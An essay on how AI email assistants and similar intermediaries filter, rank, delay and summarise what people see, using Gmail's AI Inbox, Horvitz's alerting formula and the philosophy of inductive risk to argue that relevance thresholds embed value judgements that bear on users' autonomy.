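# Protection and paternalism in AI systems that filter what people see

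## How AI systems filter, rank and delay what a person sees

An AI intermediary is an AI system that receives information meant for a person, the recipient, and determines whether, when and in what form the recipient sees it. Email assistants are the most familiar kind, but similar software can sort medical results, security alerts, or other AI systems' requests for permission to act.

Suppose an AI assistant manages Ana's inbox. One afternoon she receives a newsletter, a question from a colleague who needs an answer that night, and a notice from a clinic that her biopsy result is ready. The assistant hides the newsletter. It has to rank the colleague's question among forty other unread messages. It could hold the clinic's notice until her doctor has called, so that she does not open the pathology report alone between meetings.

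The assistant filters out the newsletter by hiding it from Ana's usual view, though a copy may remain in a folder. It ranks the colleague's question by choosing where to place it among the items she sees. It delays the clinic's notice by holding it until a set hour or until after an event such as the doctor's call. It could also summarise a message by putting its own shorter text in place of the original or above it.

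All of these operations are filtering in a wide sense, and they overlap more than their names suggest. If the colleague's question is ranked fortieth and Ana reads only ten messages before dinner, the ranking has the same effect as hiding the question. Delaying it until tomorrow morning also has that effect, though the newsletter could be delayed a week without harm. A summary filters within a message. If the colleague wrote "tonight, unless you've already told the client" and the summary gives only the deadline, Ana misses the condition, which she might have acted on.

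Several people have a stake in how the assistant handles these items. The senders (the newsletter's publisher, the colleague, the clinic) want Ana to see what they sent, and mostly can't tell whether she has. Ana wants to see some of it. The deployer, who configures the intermediary and chooses its defaults, could be a software company, Ana's employer, the clinic, or a relative who set up her phone. Other people neither sent nor received anything but depend on what Ana does next, like the client who gets the work late if she never answers her colleague. A setting that suits one of these people may be much worse for another. The deployer usually has the most say over the defaults but rarely bears the consequences when a particular message goes missing.

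### Why something has to select

The classic argument against having the assistant show Ana everything instead comes from Herbert Simon's 1971 lecture, *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World*. Simon argued that information uses up the attention of the people who receive it. An abundance of information therefore creates a shortage of attention, which people have to allocate among more sources than they could ever follow. Scholars of organisations still start from this passage. *Attention and Organizations*, by Jonaityte and Warglien, quotes it at the head of the chapter.

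If Ana has one hour to read messages that would take three, two hours' worth will go unread, whatever anyone decides. Without an assistant, which ones she reads may depend on the order of arrival, since most inboxes put the newest message on top, or on the subject lines, or on her own tired skimming at six o'clock. None of these is neutral between the newsletter and the colleague's message, and a publisher can exploit the order of arrival by sending mail at the right hour.

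Simon also argued that a new information system relieves the people around it only if it takes in more information than it puts out. Many assistants could fail this test. One that sends Ana a digest of her forty messages, a notification about each urgent one and three draft replies to check may give her more to read than she had before.

Simon's argument shows only that some selection will happen. It doesn't show that software should do the selecting or that whoever builds the software should choose the standard, and it doesn't address whether Ana should know what she isn't seeing. A person can accept the argument and still want to do her own skimming.

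### From fixed rules to software that interprets

Software sorted mail long before anyone called it an assistant. A fixed rule has the form "if the message comes from this address, put it in that folder". Ana could write such a rule herself, reread it a year later, and predict what it would do with any message. But the rule would ignore the message's content, so if it filed everything from the newsletter's address, it would also file the one issue warning her that her payment had failed.

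Gmail's tabs, which divide an inbox into Primary, Promotions, Social, Updates and Forums, already differ somewhat from this. Google's *6 Gmail AI features to help save you time* explains that they use a mixture of machine learning and rules of thumb, drawing on signals such as who sent the message. A user who disagrees can drag a message to another tab, and the system learns from the correction. There is therefore no sharp line between old filters and new ones. But the tabs only move whole messages between a few visible places, and Ana can open each of them.

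Language models let an intermediary sort messages by what they mean. In Android Authority's *I thought I’d hate Gmail’s new AI Inbox, but it’s surprisingly great* (2026), for example, a reviewer describes getting dozens of nearly identical notices a month from the online forum of their apartment complex. The subject line of one mentioned only a new post on the wall, but the body contained a warning about unauthorised parking, which Gmail's software picked out. A rule about senders or subject lines could have caught that notice only by letting through all the others.

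The same review also reports that when the reviewer and the reviewer's partner received the same emails, the software sometimes highlighted them for only one of the two. There may be a sensible reason for this in the history of the two accounts, but neither partner could have predicted it the way Ana can predict her folder rule. A person who can't predict a filter has a hard time knowing when to check what it left out.

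Recipients can now also write the instructions in ordinary language, which gives them more control, though less than it may seem. In TechRadar's *I closed my inbox and waited to see how the afternoon went*, published in September 2026, Eric Hal Schwartz describes setting up OpenAI's ChatGPT to monitor every message that reached his Gmail account. It was to interrupt him only when a message created an actual obligation, and to have a draft reply ready when it did. Schwartz chose that standard, but the software has to interpret "obligation" for each message, including ambiguous ones such as a friend's invitation or a colleague's "any thoughts?", and it alerts him only to the messages it classifies as obligations.

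Interpretation matters most in summarising, because a fixed rule can move a message but can't restate it. Amanda Caswell, who happily uses Gmail's summaries, warns in Tom's Guide's *I don’t use AI to write my emails* that they can drop a qualification or make two people who disagree seem closer to consensus than the thread supports. She goes back to the original messages for deadlines, exact quotes and final decisions. This is one user's experience, and she gives no error rate, but such mistakes matter because recipients can't tell from a smooth summary that a qualification is missing.

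### Gmail's AI Inbox

Google says that three billion people use Gmail, so its choices about what to show them matter more than most. In January 2026, it announced AI Inbox in *Gmail is entering the Gemini era* (Gemini is Google's family of AI models), describing it as a way to clear out clutter and bring up what matters. AI Inbox ranks people as well as messages, identifying a user's "VIPs" from how often the user emails them, the user's contacts list, and relationships it infers from the content of messages.

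*Manage to-dos and topics with AI Inbox*, a Google help page from the feature's beta period, describes the two sections a user sees on opening AI Inbox. "Suggested to-dos" lists messages that seem to call for action and shows the action in bold, such as a bill to pay and its due date. "Topics to catch up on" gathers news from separate threads into short summaries on topics such as a coming trip or a recent purchase. Each item links to the email behind it, and the user can mark a to-do as done, remove it or rate it. Google also told Android Authority at launch that the software works out whether someone has already looked at a suggested task from signals such as reading, archiving or deleting the email, though a person may read an email and then forget to do the task.

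AI Inbox excludes many emails without assessing their importance. It draws only on the Primary tab, so emails Gmail has sorted into Promotions or Social can't appear. It also skips spam and anything the user has archived, deleted, muted or snoozed. According to the same help page, it doesn't support attachments, encrypted emails, or inboxes that one person manages for another.

Google's *Add or remove inbox categories in Gmail* describes the Updates tab as the place for automated confirmations, notifications, statements and reminders that may not need immediate attention. A clinic's automatic notice that Ana's result is ready fits that description quite well. If Gmail files it there, an older sorting step built for shipping confirmations will have kept it out of AI Inbox, and no one will have considered whether Ana should read it before her doctor calls. AI Inbox might still show the notice.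 The Android Authority reviewer saw bills and receipts there, which also sound like Updates, so the categories evidently don't work exactly as described, or not for every account. Ana would have trouble finding out in advance whether the notice would appear.

In January only testers whom Google had picked could use AI Inbox. Google then opened a beta to American subscribers to its AI Ultra plan, which cost $250 a month, as Android Authority reported. In May it extended the feature to its cheaper AI Plus and AI Pro plans, and in October it began to offer it to organisations that pay for Workspace, its office suite. Mehta (2026), in *More Gmail users can now use Gemini to skim through work emails*, notes that the feature was still available only in the United States and in English, and that people with personal accounts needed a paid AI subscription. According to Google's announcement, reproduced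 in Releasebot's *Gmail Updates & Release Notes* (2026), workplace administrators get no control over the feature. Google is therefore the deployer here, even if Ana's employer pays for her account.

As 2026 ends, far more people can get an AI summary of an email thread than an AI-generated list of what to read. Google made thread summaries free for personal accounts at the January launch, starting in the United States. *Google brings Gemini email summaries and writing tools to more Gmail users* (Sood, 2026) reports that the company began extending them in November to many more people who use Gmail through a workplace or school.

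### People who stop looking

AI Inbox appears alongside the ordinary inbox, and users can turn it off in the settings. It technically hides nothing, but how much that helps a person depends on whether they still open the ordinary inbox.

M.G. Siegler, who writes the technology newsletter *Spyglass*, used to empty his inbox every day, mostly by snoozing messages so that they would come back later. He says he was probably spending more time managing email than answering it. In *Blame My AI Agent*, Siegler (2026) describes handing this work over to AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. He was testing Meta's Muse, OpenAI's ChatGPT Dots and Anthropic's Claude Duet. At first he didn't trust them and kept checking the inbox himself, but a few months later he was comfortable leaving it to them. Each agent gives him a summary in the morning, and he has also built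 a page that lists which messages need a reply and by when.

He will not let the agents write for him because he wants to know what goes out under his name and finds reviewing their drafts tedious. The drafts fail Simon's test in a small way, since reviewing them takes more attention than they save.

Siegler thinks the agents are very good at picking out what matters, and he may be right. But his report is limited evidence about the messages they get wrong, because someone who no longer reads the inbox only learns of a missed email when its sender complains or a deadline passes. He is also an unusual case, a technology writer who runs three systems over the same mail, so one might catch what another drops. The Android Authority reviewer was more cautious after a few weeks with a different product, concluding that AI Inbox works as a safety net and probably filters out too much. Caswell still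 scans the rest of her inbox because a routine-looking message may relate to an important conversation outside email, which the software couldn't follow.

The senders didn't agree to any of this. Siegler jokes that anyone who hasn't had a reply from him should blame his agent, and he expects "my AI agent didn't flag this for me" to become a common excuse. Ana's colleague, still waiting for a reply tonight, can no longer assume that Ana is busy or doesn't want to answer, because Ana may never have seen the question.

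Siegler chose his agents and can dismiss them, but other recipients will have an intermediary that somebody else set up, and some of them are responsible for more than their own correspondence. Human oversight of AI means that a person can follow what an AI system is doing and can correct or stop it. That oversight depends on what reaches the person, because they can't refuse a request that a filter has hidden from them.

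Ana's autonomy is at stake. In philosophy, autonomy means governing one's own life by one's own judgement and values. Paternalism is, roughly, interfering with a person without their consent for their own good. Holding back the clinic's notice raises both ideas, while hiding a newsletter hardly seems to raise either, though the software does much the same thing in both cases. This is so even though whoever set the rule may have meant only to be kind. When does such filtering serve the recipient, and when does it take away decisions that were theirs to make?

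## Why judging relevance and urgency is a value judgement

To decide whether to interrupt Ana with her colleague's question, the assistant needs more than a prediction of how urgent the message is. Researchers at Microsoft worked through this problem in the late 1990s, and their solution is a useful example because it separates the predictions from the other numbers the decision needs.

### The price of an interruption

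*Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel, 1999) sets out the decision theory behind Priorities, a system that ranked email by urgency and could notify the user when something urgent arrived. Microsoft began using Priorities internally in 1998 and, on its page for the paper, describes it as an ancestor of Outlook's focused inbox. Later products may use a different formula, but any system that interrupts people has to assign values to the same quantities somehow.

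The formula compares what Ana loses by reading a message late with what she loses if the assistant interrupts her now. To estimate the loss from delay, Horvitz and colleagues sort messages into urgency classes and give each class an hourly rate of loss while the message is unread. A classifier estimates the probability that a new message belongs to each class, using clues such as the sender, the number of recipients and phrases like "as soon as possible". The message's *expected criticality* is the average loss for each hour of delay, calculated by multiplying each class's hourly loss by its probability and adding up the results.

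Suppose the assistant gives the colleague's message a 5% chance of being urgent. An hour's delay costs 60 units if it is urgent and 1 unit if it isn't. (All the numbers for Ana are invented.) Then:

expected criticality = (0.05 × 60) + (0.95 × 1) = 3.95 units an hour

Ana looks at her inbox from time to time anyway, so an alert helps only by shortening the delay before she looks. The value of an immediate alert is the expected criticality multiplied by the time she would probably take to look without one. If she would take two hours, the alert is worth 2 × 3.95 = 7.9 units. A later alert is worth less because some of the loss has already happened.

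The cost of the alert depends on what Ana is doing. Horvitz and colleagues estimate this with a probabilistic model that draws on the user's calendar, keyboard and mouse activity, and even the sound in the office. It distinguishes states of attention such as concentrated writing, a meeting, casual conversation and travel, and each state has its own cost of interruption. Say there is an 80% chance that Ana is concentrating, when an interruption costs 10 units, and a 20% chance that she is chatting, when it costs 2:

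expected cost of the alert = (0.8 × 10) + (0.2 × 2) = 8.4 units

The rule is to send an alert when its value exceeds its cost. Since 7.9 is less than 8.4, the assistant holds the message.

If the hourly penalty for delaying an urgent message rises from 60 to 70, the expected criticality becomes 4.45, the alert is worth 8.9 units, and the assistant interrupts Ana. The only change is in how bad it is to leave an urgent message waiting. The message, the chance that it is urgent, and the chance that Ana is concentrating are all the same, and she would still look at her inbox in two hours.

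Other changes could also have altered the assistant's decision. If the chance that Ana is concentrating were 70%, the alert's expected harm would be 7.6 units and the assistant would send it. But whether Ana is concentrating is a question of fact that a colleague could check by looking in on her, and nobody can check the values 60 and 70 in that way.

Someone could investigate the consequences of delay. An hour's delay might mean an awkward apology for Ana, a spoilt evening for her colleague and a late start for the client. Those are facts, or at least predictions, but to turn them into a number, someone has to judge how the colleague's evening compares with an hour of Ana's concentration, and whether the client's late start counts at all. Suppose the apology counts for 20 units, the evening for 40 and the late start for 10. If the assistant counts the losses to Ana and her colleague, the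 total is 60 and it holds the message. If it also counts the client's, the total is 70 and it interrupts. If it counts only Ana's, the alert has a value of 3.9 units, far too low to justify interrupting her. The losses that Horvitz and colleagues mention, such as a missed meeting or a lost chance to bid, fall mostly on the user, but their formula would work equally well if it included losses to more people.

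Horvitz and colleagues acknowledge that the constant hourly cost is a simplification. Ana's colleague needs an answer tonight, so the first few hours may matter very little and the last one a great deal. They also point out that the cost of an alert depends on its design. A notice that covers the middle of the screen until dismissed is more disruptive than one that appears and fades by itself, so a designer can sometimes make an alert worth sending by making it less intrusive. Grouping messages can also help. Two messages like the colleague's would be worth 15.8 units together, and a single alert about both might disrupt the user much less than two separate ones. Horvitz and colleagues add that summing the values can exaggerate the benefit when the messages belong to the same conversation.

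### Who supplied the numbers

When Horvitz and colleagues built Priorities, they defined the urgency classes and assigned a cost to each. They trained the classifier on about 1,500 messages that people had sorted into high and low priority, then tested it on 250 high-priority and 250 low-priority messages that a user had picked from a large inbox. One of the three researchers also rated the urgency of 200 messages, received over three days, on a scale from 1 to 100. The correlation between his scores and the software's was 0.9, where 1 would be a perfect linear match.

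That is an impressive result for 1999, but it mostly shows that software can reproduce one person's ranking. Someone else might have scored the same 200 messages differently. The clues available to Priorities included the sender's place in Microsoft's organisational hierarchy relative to the user. Such a clue might predict quite well which messages people treat as urgent, but whether a manager's vague question *should* come before a junior colleague's precise one isn't something that more messages would settle. (People who review the actions of AI agents similarly disagree about which ones are risky.)

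The test also had as many urgent messages as unimportant ones, which few inboxes do. If only five messages in a hundred are urgent, software that never interrupts Ana is right 95% of the time. *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling* (Karaca, 2021) makes the same point about cancer screening, where a model that classified every patient as healthy could be highly accurate and completely useless. Asking for the most accurate filter therefore doesn't avoid the value judgement, because accuracy counts every error as equally bad, and here the errors clearly aren't.

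### Inductive risk

Philosophers of science had been arguing about a more general version of this problem since the mid-twentieth century. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner (1953) observed that scientists accept and reject hypotheses that evidence never completely verifies, so they have to decide when the evidence is strong enough. Rudner argued that this depends on how ethically serious a mistake would be. For example, a factory inspector should be very sure before accepting that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, but can be much less sure before accepting that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects.

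Rudner distinguished his argument from two more familiar complaints, that scientists choose their topics according to their values and that they have human prejudices. Defenders of value-free science could grant both and reply that choosing a topic comes before the science starts, while prejudice is a fault to be reduced. Neither reply answers Rudner's argument, because even a perfectly unprejudiced inspector or email filter engineer still has to decide how much certainty is enough.

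*Inductive risk* is the risk of error in going beyond the evidence. Douglas (2000) used studies of dioxin, a toxic chemical, to argue in *Inductive risk and values in science* that this risk arises during research as well as at the final verdict. She argued that scientists need values that aren't purely about evidence wherever an error could have consequences beyond science. More recently, Johnson's *Are Algorithms Value-Free?* has extended the argument to machine learning, whose programs also draw uncertain conclusions from limited data. Sterkenburg's *Values in Machine Learning* recounts Johnson's argument with the example of software that detects human shapes. We could accept more mistakes from the software if it switched on an office light than if it helped a self-driving car avoid people.

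For a filter, the argument goes like this:

1. A filter can't be certain which messages matter.
2. It has to show or hold each message anyway, so it needs a threshold, a score above which it shows or interrupts. Moving the threshold trades misses (important items it holds back) against false alarms (unimportant items it shows).
3. The evidence about the messages doesn't fix how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one miss.
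4. Any threshold therefore expresses a judgement about how bad misses and false alarms are, and this is a value judgement.

The uncertainty hardly needs defending. Even Ana's colleague may not know, when he writes, whether the client will still want the work tonight.

To illustrate the trade-off, suppose five out of a hundred messages are urgent and Ana can choose among three thresholds.

| Threshold | Interruptions | Misses | False alarms |
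|---|---|---|---|
| High | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Middle | 8 | 1 | 4 |
| Low | 20 | 0 | 15 |

The high threshold is best if a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm, the middle one if a miss is five times as bad, and the low one if it is twenty times as bad. Three people could therefore agree on every figure in the table and still have good reason to choose different rows.

Engineers often draw such options as a curve, with one error rate plotted against another for every possible threshold. Horvitz and colleagues published one for Priorities. As *Machine Decisions and Human Consequences* (2018) explains, engineers use these curves to compare scoring methods across all thresholds, but someone has to pick a particular threshold before the system goes into use. (The vocabulary can confuse. A spam filter looks for spam, so engineers call a good email in the spam folder a "false positive". For the person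 waiting for that email, it is a miss.)

A simple formula gives the best threshold for showing a message. Let *p* be the probability that the message is important, *F* the harm from a false alarm and *M* the harm from a miss, and suppose correct decisions do no harm. Showing the message has an expected harm of (1 − *p*) × *F*, the chance of a false alarm times its harm. Holding it has an expected harm of *p* × *M*. Showing is therefore better when *p* is greater than *F* / (*F* + *M*). If a miss is nineteen times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/20, or 5%.

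Ana's case fits this if "cost" means how much worse the wrong decision is than the right one. With an hourly cost of 60, wrongly holding an urgent message for two hours is 111.6 units worse than interrupting her (120 minus 8.4). Wrongly interrupting her with an ordinary message is 6.4 units worse than holding it (8.4 minus 2). So a miss is about 17 times as bad as a false alarm, and the threshold is 5.4%. With an hourly cost of 70, the ratio rises to about 21 and the threshold falls to 4.6%. The colleague's message, at 5%, lies between the two thresholds.

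Any threshold therefore implies a judgement about how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm, even if nobody wrote that judgement down. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020), which deals with decisions such as whether to detain a defendant, calls thresholds "value-laden" for this reason. Even a cut-off of 50%, which may look neutral, is right only if a miss is exactly as bad as a false alarm. Hardly anyone believes that missing a biopsy result is only as bad as being shown an unwanted shop newsletter.

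A modeller can also build the exchange rate into a model during training, before there is any threshold to set. Karaca describes a bank that trains a model to tell low-risk from high-risk borrowers. The modeller can first assign one cost to rejecting a good customer and another to accepting a bad one, and training then looks for the model with the lowest total cost. A cautious bank and an adventurous bank would get different models from the same records. An email company could do the same with misses and false alarms, and a user who later moved a slider would be adjusting a model already shaped by the company's weighting of those errors.

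### How far the argument reaches

Some questions about a filter are factual. If the software gives each message in a large batch a 5% chance of being urgent, about one in twenty should turn out to be urgent, by whatever definition of urgent the software uses. If half of them do, the software's estimate is wrong, whatever anyone's priorities are. Karaca similarly treats measuring how well a model fits its test data as free of social values, but not judging whether that fit is good enough for the model's intended use.

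Some comparisons between filters don't depend on the exchange rate between misses and false alarms. A filter that produces fewer of both than another is better for anyone who dislikes them. The choice becomes contentious only when one filter has fewer misses and the other has fewer false alarms.

Better prediction also reduces the number of cases that depend on a value judgement. *Humble Machines* (2022) illustrates how a threshold moves as one kind of error becomes worse than the other, and how more informative data can separate the two classes better, leaving less error to distribute. With a threshold of either 60 or 70, Ana's assistant would interrupt her if it were certain that the message was urgent and hold the message if it were certain that it was ordinary. The dispute between 60 and 70 matters only for messages near the threshold. But someone would still have to decide which messages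 count as urgent, and for many messages there may never be enough information to be certain.

Another worry is that nobody seems to be making the value judgement. An engineer may leave a threshold at its default setting without considering how it affects users. With a language model, there may be no threshold in the code. Eric Hal Schwartz told ChatGPT to interrupt him only for real obligations, but didn't say how sure it should be before interrupting. How cautious it is must depend on its training and on whatever else OpenAI built around it, and perhaps nobody at the company considered how cautious it should be with email.

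Magnus (2021), in *The scope of inductive risk*, discusses cases like this, including the use of opaque algorithms and the unreflective application of conventions. He concedes that they are counterexamples if the argument is about the personal values of whoever makes the judgement. But he suggests that the values in a choice may belong to an institution or to people who acted earlier, which doesn't require the software to have values of its own.

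Sterkenburg borrows a distinction between the reason that motivates a choice and the reason that would justify it. The engineer may have left the default alone because it was five o'clock on a Friday, but that wouldn't justify the threshold to Ana. A good justification would have to compare the harm done by misses with the harm done by false alarms. Sterkenburg thinks some arguments that machine learning is value-laden are too hasty and neglect the ordinary evidential reasons for designing an algorithm one way rather than another. But he accepts that other values inevitably come in when engineers put those reasons into practice.

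### Could the assistant just report the odds?

The best-known reply to Rudner, Jeffrey's *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), would take the value judgement away from the expert. Jeffrey agreed that nobody can sensibly accept or reject a hypothesis without weighing the consequences of error. He concluded that scientists shouldn't accept or reject hypotheses, but should work out how probable they are and leave the decisions to the people who have to act on them.

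Jeffrey's example is a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus. A physician wants to know whether to give it to a child, and a veterinarian whether to give it to a monkey. Both decisions depend on the same hypothesis, that the vaccine is safe, but a mistake would be much worse for the child. If a scientist simply declared the vaccine safe or unsafe, that verdict couldn't suit both decisions. If the scientist reports a probability instead, the physician and the veterinarian can each combine it with the stakes in their own case.

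Rudner had anticipated this. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 5% must first accept the hypothesis that it is 5%, and that accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgement. Jeffrey replied that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities, or any other hypotheses, but he counted Rudner's objection among the most serious difficulties for his view and admitted that these difficulties might be fatal to it. In practice, someone has to decide whether a set of predictions is good enough to rely on. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) discusses this using the example of a contest to predict how people's lives would turn out. Wrongly concluding that lives are hard to predict could make policy less effective, while wrongly concluding that they are easy to predict could inflate hopes for algorithmic policies and harm the people those policies are meant to benefit.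 A company that declares its urgency scores reliable takes a similar but smaller risk.

Philosophers haven't settled the dispute. Henschen (2021), in *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?*, argues that Rudner's defenders, including Douglas, have failed to refute Jeffrey. Brown and Stegenga, in *The Validity of the Argument from Inductive Risk*, repair a small flaw in a recent reconstruction of the argument so that its conclusion follows from its premises, but they leave open whether the premises are true.

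Jeffrey's objection concerns people whose job is to inform others, but an AI intermediary also has to act. It must do something with the colleague's message, and holding it for two hours is an action. That puts the AI in the position of the physician rather than the scientist. Jeffrey himself says that a rational choice of action depends on how good or bad the possible outcomes are, as well as how likely they are. So even if he was right to keep value judgements out of science, a filter has to make them when it chooses which messages to show and which to hold.

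If the assistant only informed Ana and never acted, it would pass on all forty messages with their scores and leave her to weigh the 5% against her afternoon. If each score arrived as a separate alert, at 8.4 units of attention each, the forty would take 336 units, mostly for messages that could wait. She would also have to open many of them, because "5% urgent" means little unless she knows what the message is about. The assistant would fail Simon's test because it would put out more information than it takes in.

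The assistant could instead leave the scores in a list for Ana to consult when she likes. That wouldn't interrupt her, but her inbox would be the same as before with an extra column, and the colleague's question might go unread until tomorrow. If the assistant sorted the list by score, it would be ranking again, and if it replaced the scores with a label such as "urgent", someone would have to choose the score at which the label applies. Steele's *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* defends Rudner partly by appealing to the form in which scientists have to communicate their results to policymakers. An assistant talking to a busy person is in a similar position, because any report short enough to be useful to Ana will have left something out.

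However, Jeffrey's argument does count against a single default. A company that sets one threshold for all its users ignores differences in what is at stake for them, as Jeffrey's scientist would by declaring the vaccine safe for both the physician and the veterinarian. A surgeon on call and a novelist finishing a chapter may get messages that are equally likely to be urgent but need quite different treatment. Jeffrey allowed the scientist either to report the probability or to decide each case separately according to what is at stake. A filter could decide separately for each recipient if it knew how bad each kind of error would be for them. Letting users set their own thresholds is one way to supply this information, but very few people could say whether an hour's delay does them 60 units of harm or 70.

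### Learning the costs from behaviour

Perhaps nobody needs to specify how much each message matters. If Ana regularly interrupts her work to answer this colleague but never for a newsletter, the software could estimate from her behaviour how much she values each. The value judgement would then be hers rather than an engineer's.

Microsoft's researchers took early steps in this direction. According to the company's page for *Attention-Sensitive Alerting*, Priorities could learn from how people handled their email and from what they told it directly. A related system, BusyBody, used a person's desktop activity, conversation and location to estimate how disruptive an interruption would be. It was part of longer studies that applied machine learning to interruption. Another system, Notification Platform, assigned a dollar value to each incoming item.

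Estimating the costs from what each person does is likely to be more accurate than having an engineer guess them for millions of strangers. Behaviour can also correct what people say about themselves. A man who says every message from his manager is urgent, but usually leaves them until Friday, may be wrong about his own priorities.

Ana opens messages for many reasons, and the harm of delay is only one of them. She may open a sale announcement within seconds because the subject line is clever and she is bored, and leave the clinic's notice unopened for a day because she is frightened of it. Software that took quick opening as a sign of urgency would rank messages from shops as more urgent than messages from clinics. If someone asked Ana about it on a quiet morning, she would probably rank them the other way round. How often people's clicks differ from their considered judgements in ordinary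 email is an empirical question, but the messages people dread are often among the most harmful to miss.

More data would help with some of this. The software might detect that Ana apologises when she answers the clinic late, or that she deletes the sale announcements without buying anything. But someone has to decide whether an apology is better evidence of what matters to her than a click, and the record of her behaviour doesn't settle that. Whoever decides relies on an idea of what Ana would want on reflection, which is what the software was supposed to infer from her behaviour.

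The filter also affects the behaviour it learns from. If it holds the colleague's messages until evening, Ana will answer them in the evening, and it will look as if she prefers to deal with them then. A message she never sees produces no clicks. To find out whether it is holding too much, the software would have to show her some messages it expects to be unimportant, interrupting her partly in order to learn. How many of these interruptions she should accept again depends on how bad misses are compared with false alarms.

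Even a perfect estimate of the harm to Ana would leave out harm to others, except to the extent that she already takes it into account. Her clicks don't show that the client started late. If she tends to neglect requests from junior colleagues, a filter that has learned from her will neglect them more consistently than she does, because she sometimes has second thoughts.

This doesn't mean that the filter should always follow what Ana says on reflection. People describe the lives they would like to lead, and she might ask for no personal messages during working hours and then be miserable without them. When her clicks and her considered view disagree, choosing between them requires a judgement about how she should spend her attention. A deployer that trains its filter on clicks alone has made that judgement, and may not have noticed, because nobody had to enter a number for how much each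 should count.

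## When selecting information decides the outcome

Ana still has to act on the information that reaches her, however a deployer weighs misses against false alarms. The assistant can leave much of the decision to her or only a little.

If the assistant puts the colleague's question at the top of Ana's inbox, it influences her choice. She is more likely to answer, but she can still read the question and go out to dinner. If three friends suggest plans for Saturday and the assistant files one suggestion under Promotions because it contains a link to buy tickets, it narrows her choice. She still chooses, but only between the other two. If the assistant holds the colleague's question until tomorrow morning, it settles the matter itself, because Ana doesn't answer tonight and never decided not to.

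### How far order influences people

Much of the evidence on influence comes from social media, where researchers can rearrange what people see and question them afterwards. In the summer of 2024, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues rearranged the X feeds of American Democrats and Republicans (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025). The 1,256 people who completed the study had installed a browser extension that intercepted their feeds. A language model scored each political post for eight kinds of antidemocratic attitude or partisan animosity, such as support for partisan violence, and the researchers treated a post as hostile if it expressed at least four.

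The extension changed nothing for the first three days. Over the next seven, it pushed hostile posts far down the feed for about half of the 727 people in one experiment, and added hostile posts for about half of the 529 people in another. The day after, participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Those who had hostile posts pushed down were 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.15 to 4.06. Those who had hostile posts added were 2.48 degrees colder than theirs, with an interval from 0.17 to 4.79. Both intervals come close to zero, so the true effects could be tiny, but the two experiments moved people in opposite directions by similar amounts, which is reassuring. About three-quarters of the participants hadn't noticed the extension affecting their experience of X.

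Only the experiment that pushed posts down tested the effect of order, because the other one added posts from other people's feeds. Those posts moved down so far that participants saw 91% fewer of them than the control group did, so the new order worked mainly by keeping posts out of sight. Ranking a colleague's question fortieth would have the same effect. Although attitudes shifted, Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in what people did on X, including how often they reposted or liked things and how long they stayed.

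A larger and longer experiment also found small effects. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative algorithms on 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X over six months. Two only reordered posts. One of these moved up posts that showed qualities such as curiosity and compassion, and had no significant effect on hostility between the parties. The other also moved down insults and outrage, and reduced hostility by 0.042 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary). The two results weren't significantly different from each other, so this doesn't establish that moving posts down made the difference. Averaged over all five algorithms, the reduction was 0.027 standard deviations, and support for partisan violence didn't change detectably.

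Earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram, including one that restored the chronological feed, found no effect on polarization. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible explanation. In 2023, the researchers randomly assigned 4,965 American users to X's algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks. People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithm moved towards conservative positions on policy and current events by 0.12 standard deviations. People who switched the other way didn't move back. X's algorithm adds posts as well as reordering them, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of order, but the algorithm did change whom people chose to follow. About 12% of those who switched to it followed a conservative account afterwards, compared with 8% of those who stayed on the chronological feed.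 People who leave the algorithm still follow the accounts they found through it, which may be why leaving has so little effect. Gauthier and colleagues caution that people who initially chose different feeds may also differ in other ways.

Rearranging a feed can shift attitudes a little, mostly by changing which posts people see at all. One message in an inbox can matter on its own, whereas a single post in a feed has many near-substitutes and nobody is waiting for the reader to answer it.

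### Three marks of a settled choice

Three questions help to tell whether a filter has made a person's choice for them. Would the person have acted differently if they had seen the item? Was it withheld until it was too late to act? Were they unaware that anything was missing?

A newsletter would almost never have changed what Ana did, unless it was the issue warning her that her payment had failed. She would have answered her colleague. She would have opened the report after seeing the clinic's notice, but even Ana might not know whether she would then have gone home early or called her sister.

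This first mark is harder to apply when messages matter only in combination. Suppose an estate agent writes that a flat Ana liked is back on the market, and the same afternoon her bank writes that it has approved a larger loan. She can't afford the flat without the loan and has no other use for the loan, so she would have made an offer if she had seen both messages, but seeing only one would have changed nothing. If the assistant held back both, someone checking each message separately would conclude that neither mattered. The question has to be whether Ana would have acted differently had she seen everything the assistant held back, which is much harder to answer.

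Ana might have missed the colleague's question even without the assistant, since in an ordinary inbox it might have sat under thirty newer messages. Not seeing it would still have decided the outcome, but we could hardly blame the assistant.

Delaying the colleague's question until morning matters, though a two-hour delay may not. A newsletter can usually wait a week. If the assistant holds the clinic's notice until the doctor calls at five, Ana can still make every decision about treatment, but she can no longer choose to read the result by herself first. Whether the delay lasted too long for her to act therefore depends on which choice we mean.

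The chance to act often shrinks gradually. Suppose the clinic's notice also offered follow-up appointments, and by the time Ana sees it, Tuesday's is gone and the next is in three weeks. She can still book one, so strictly speaking the assistant has only narrowed her choice rather than decided for her. That difference is unlikely to matter to her if a three-week wait matters medically.

Ana is expecting a result from the clinic, so she can phone if nothing arrives. She also knows that newsletters go to a folder. But she isn't expecting the colleague's question, so she has no reason to look for it. The hard case is when she knows that the assistant holds about thirty messages a day but not what they are. The number is about the same every day, so she has no particular reason to look today, and looking would mean reading all thirty, which is the work she wanted to avoid.

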